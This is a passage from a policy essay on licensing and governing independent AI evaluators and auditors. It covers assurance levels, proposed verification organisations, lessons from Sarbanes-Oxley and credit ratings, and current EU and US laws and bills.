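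This is good evidence that the institute can speak frankly and be heard. But the letter suited a prime minister who had already promised to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20, and a less interested one could have ignored it. Parliament could make the institute less dependent on whoever is prime minister by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish its main findings on a set timetable. Many countries protect their statistics offices in similar ways, because ministers sometimes dislike official figures such as the unemployment rate.

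### The AI Assurance Levels

Neither institute is large enough to examine every developer continuously, and neither was set up to test hiring software. Private evaluators will have to do much of the work, and their customers need a way to tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
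|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine more of the company | Not yet feasible |
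| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At a low level of assurance, a dishonest company that claimed to monitor all its AI agents could leave fifty off the list it gave the auditor. To rule that out, the auditor would need evidence the company can't edit, such as a tamper-proof record of what all the company's chips were doing. The highest level of assurance is therefore still a research project, and no one can buy it as a service yet.

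The levels would have helped readers distinguish METR's well-informed review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report from its lightweight review of another. But the levels grade the audit rather than the company, so an auditor could establish at AAL-4 that a developer's safeguards are terrible. A developer that advertises an "AAL-4 audit" should therefore have to disclose the audit's conclusion too.

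Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically once their assumptions fail, for example when a developer replaces the monitor that an auditor tested. This would work better than an annual certificate, as long as someone outside the company learns of the change.

### Independent verification organisations

American legislators have taken up a related idea, the independent verification organisation, a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed design in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They all work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, including Humane Intelligence, so they have an interest in the subject, but much of their design would make evaluators' work harder.

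The first question in licensing private evaluators is which companies need one. A company that uses a model to draft emails probably doesn't, while one that uses the same model to screen job applicants might. Lawmakers would set the criteria for requiring an evaluator, such as how severe and reversible the harm could be, so that evaluators couldn't create work for themselves.

One example is an AI tutor for schools, built on another company's model. Before testing, an evaluator licensed for education would write a plan stating the question, the version, the pupils concerned and the evidence it needs. A committee would choose the evaluator, and a pooled fund would pay it. If the company that made the underlying model refused to share something, an arbitrator could order it to. The result would apply only to that version of the tutor in that kind of school. Parents would get a public summary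 that states the result's limits, and the schools and the two companies would get more detail.

Two of the proposals address problems that METR and Apollo have had. An evaluator could return a finding of insufficient evidence, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding records. The arbitrator's decision would be binding, whereas Apollo could only complain publicly about its access at OpenAI.

Kalkar and colleagues also propose checks on the evaluators. An oversight body would re-examine a random sample of assessments, along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. It could order new tests at the evaluator's expense or withdraw the licence. Individual evaluators would sit proficiency tests, some disguised as ordinary work, as in forensic laboratories.

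Testing evaluators on systems with planted faults could be quite informative. Suppose examiners plant 20 faults in a system and pass anyone who finds at least 16. An evaluator who typically finds 90% of faults would pass about 96% of the time, and one who finds 70% would pass about 24% of the time. But examiners can only plant faults they know about, so a good score would be weak evidence that an evaluator can find a new kind of failure.

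The design's main weakness is that it needs so many institutions. Besides the evaluators, it needs an oversight body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator, certifiers, a standards body and laboratories to validate the methods. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of these don't exist. The process could also be too slow, because leading developers release a new model about every two months. If choosing an evaluator took three weeks, resolving a dispute over access two, testing six and the company's reply two, the report would take 13 weeks.

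### Financial auditing before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

Licensing auditors did not protect Enron's investors. Arthur Andersen's auditors held the state licences that American accountants had needed since long before Enron collapsed in 2001. But Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and about $27 million for other work, and the profession largely policed itself, with accounting firms reviewing one another.

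The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 kept auditors' licences in place but changed the conditions under which they worked. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audits and can bar a firm from doing them. The Act also stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, so that executives no longer chose who checked their figures. Listed companies must fund the PCAOB even if they object to its work.

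The reform seems to have removed some bad auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after it, and that these firms were on average worse than those that stayed. But the reform didn't make auditing reliable. PCAOB staff reported that in 46% of the audits they inspected for 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

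Much of this would carry over to AI. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors", a non-profit whose standards would need government approval. The ban on consulting would carry over too, and Kalkar and colleagues say evaluators shouldn't sell advice or repairs to the companies they assess. Under such a rule, Goodfire could help OpenAI's researchers debug a model or assess OpenAI's safety, but not both. Independent directors could also hire the evaluators. At OpenAI, the committee to which Transluce can already take its complaints could do this.

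Other parts of financial auditing have no equivalent in AI evaluation yet. Accountants work to detailed common standards and can confirm a company's cash balance with its bank, but AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer, and nobody outside the company can confirm the answer. Evaluators also have to predict what a model will do in new situations, whereas accounts describe a year that has ended.

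Financial audits and AI evaluations differ most in what happens when a company refuses to cooperate. An auditor who can't get the records can decline to give an opinion, and an American company without an audit opinion can't properly file its accounts or stay listed for long. An AI developer whose evaluator reports insufficient evidence can usually launch anyway. The finding that Kalkar and colleagues propose will worry developers only if a regulator, a large customer or an insurer acts on it.

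### The law so far

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, developers who sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is reasonable today, but it lets developers skip outside testing when there aren't enough evaluators.

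Unlike the voluntary code, the EU AI Act is binding. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including the source code, and fine a developer that refuses. No contract between a developer and an evaluator grants powers close to these, but they are of little use without staff, and the EU AI Office has been short of staff.

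American law is more scattered. California's SB 53, from 2025, makes large frontier developers publish how they use outside assessors but doesn't make them use any. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports rather than outside audits. Several states went further in 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues list their laws along with the main proposals:

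| Law or bill | Status | Must developers accept outside evaluation? | Who licenses or approves the evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No | The state, for a pilot with up to five organisations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody, but auditors must be competent and financially independent |
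| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No | The attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | The American testing centre |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, every six months | The Commerce Department |

California will approve evaluators but won't require developers to use them, while Illinois will require audits without any approval process for auditors. A second California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029, and Virginia has ordered a study of whether verification organisations would be useful.

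Connecticut rewards companies that volunteer for evaluation by letting those that pass use the result to support their defence in a civil case. This may attract more companies than an appeal to good citizenship. The reward also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to companies, since they could use an undeserved pass against someone their product had harmed.

Both federal bills would put licensing in the Commerce Department, and the Great American AI Act would have the testing centre issue the licences. The centre is an odd choice because it is small and has no permanent leader. Licensing by the department would also make evaluators dependent on an administration that promotes AI, and the Great American AI Act would override some state laws that might otherwise provide a second check. The draft would protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Some protection is sensible,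 because a rich developer could bankrupt a small evaluator with a weak claim, but this version would also protect careless evaluators.

The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed its accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). They agreed to standards that include independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November his administration hadn't said how it would check that the companies were policing themselves.

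### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues write that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage.

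A decent argument against requiring a licence is that good evaluators could start work immediately, and officials couldn't keep out one whose findings they disliked. But developers benefit from hiring friendly evaluators, and without a licence somebody else would have to stop them.

The bigger problem is the bill's threshold for government action, which requires an imminent catastrophe. An early warning, such as METR's in November about Anthropic's models, could never justify intervention under that test. The threshold also wouldn't cover a hiring tool that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws.

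### What licensing would cost

Evaluators that depend on developers for contracts have a reason to be lenient. Licensing makes leniency much riskier if an oversight body can withdraw a licence for hiding a bad result. Developers would also find it harder to shop around for a lenient evaluator if all evaluators had to meet the same minimum standard. But licensing could leave the field with too few evaluators, working to outdated rules and overseen by people too close to the industry.

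Credit ratings are the worst precedent for licensing evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the American government officially recognised only a few rating agencies, and banks paid them to rate bundles of mortgages. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Official status made investors trust the ratings more without making the agencies any more careful. Licensing AI evaluators could have the same effect if developers still chose and paid them.

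A demanding licence would favour METR and Accenture, which can afford lawyers and secure offices, over a university group with one good idea about detecting deception. The exit of audit firms after Sarbanes-Oxley was mostly a good thing because hundreds remained, but AI evaluation can't lose many evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose scaling the paperwork to the evaluator's size and licensing each one only for particular kinds of work, so that a specialist in medical AI could qualify without proving that it can test for cyberattacks.

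California's law passed in September 2026 and gives evaluators until 2028 to get approval. At one release every two months, a leading developer will have released about seven more models by the start of that year. Rules that prescribe particular tests would be out of date almost immediately. A licensing body could instead regulate matters that change more slowly, such as conflicts of interest, record-keeping and what a report must disclose, and let evaluators choose their methods as long as they justify them.

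A body that licenses AI evaluators risks capture, because the people who know enough to do the licensing mostly come from the evaluators and developers. The PCAOB had this problem with KPMG, one of the firms it inspects. KPMG hired some of the PCAOB's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB was about to inspect. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and other misconduct. A licensing body for AI would need the same rules on job negotiations and cooling-off periods as the evaluators.

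A government can also capture a licensing body, or give it two incompatible jobs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute help set requirements for private testing firms, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. Separating standard-setting from certification is a good idea, but they also want the scheme to help British firms win business in an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. An official who has promised such growth will be reluctant to withdraw certification from a large British firm.

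Legislators could avoid the worst of these drawbacks by requiring a licence only for audits that the law demands. Anyone could still test a public model and publish the results, so officials couldn't silence a critic by refusing them a licence. The first licences could be provisional, with a public register of each evaluator's clients and conflicts of interest. The licensing body could re-check a sample of reports before it writes detailed rules. Developers' duty to give evaluators access should start at the same time as licensing, because a licensed evaluator can't audit records it isn't allowed to see.
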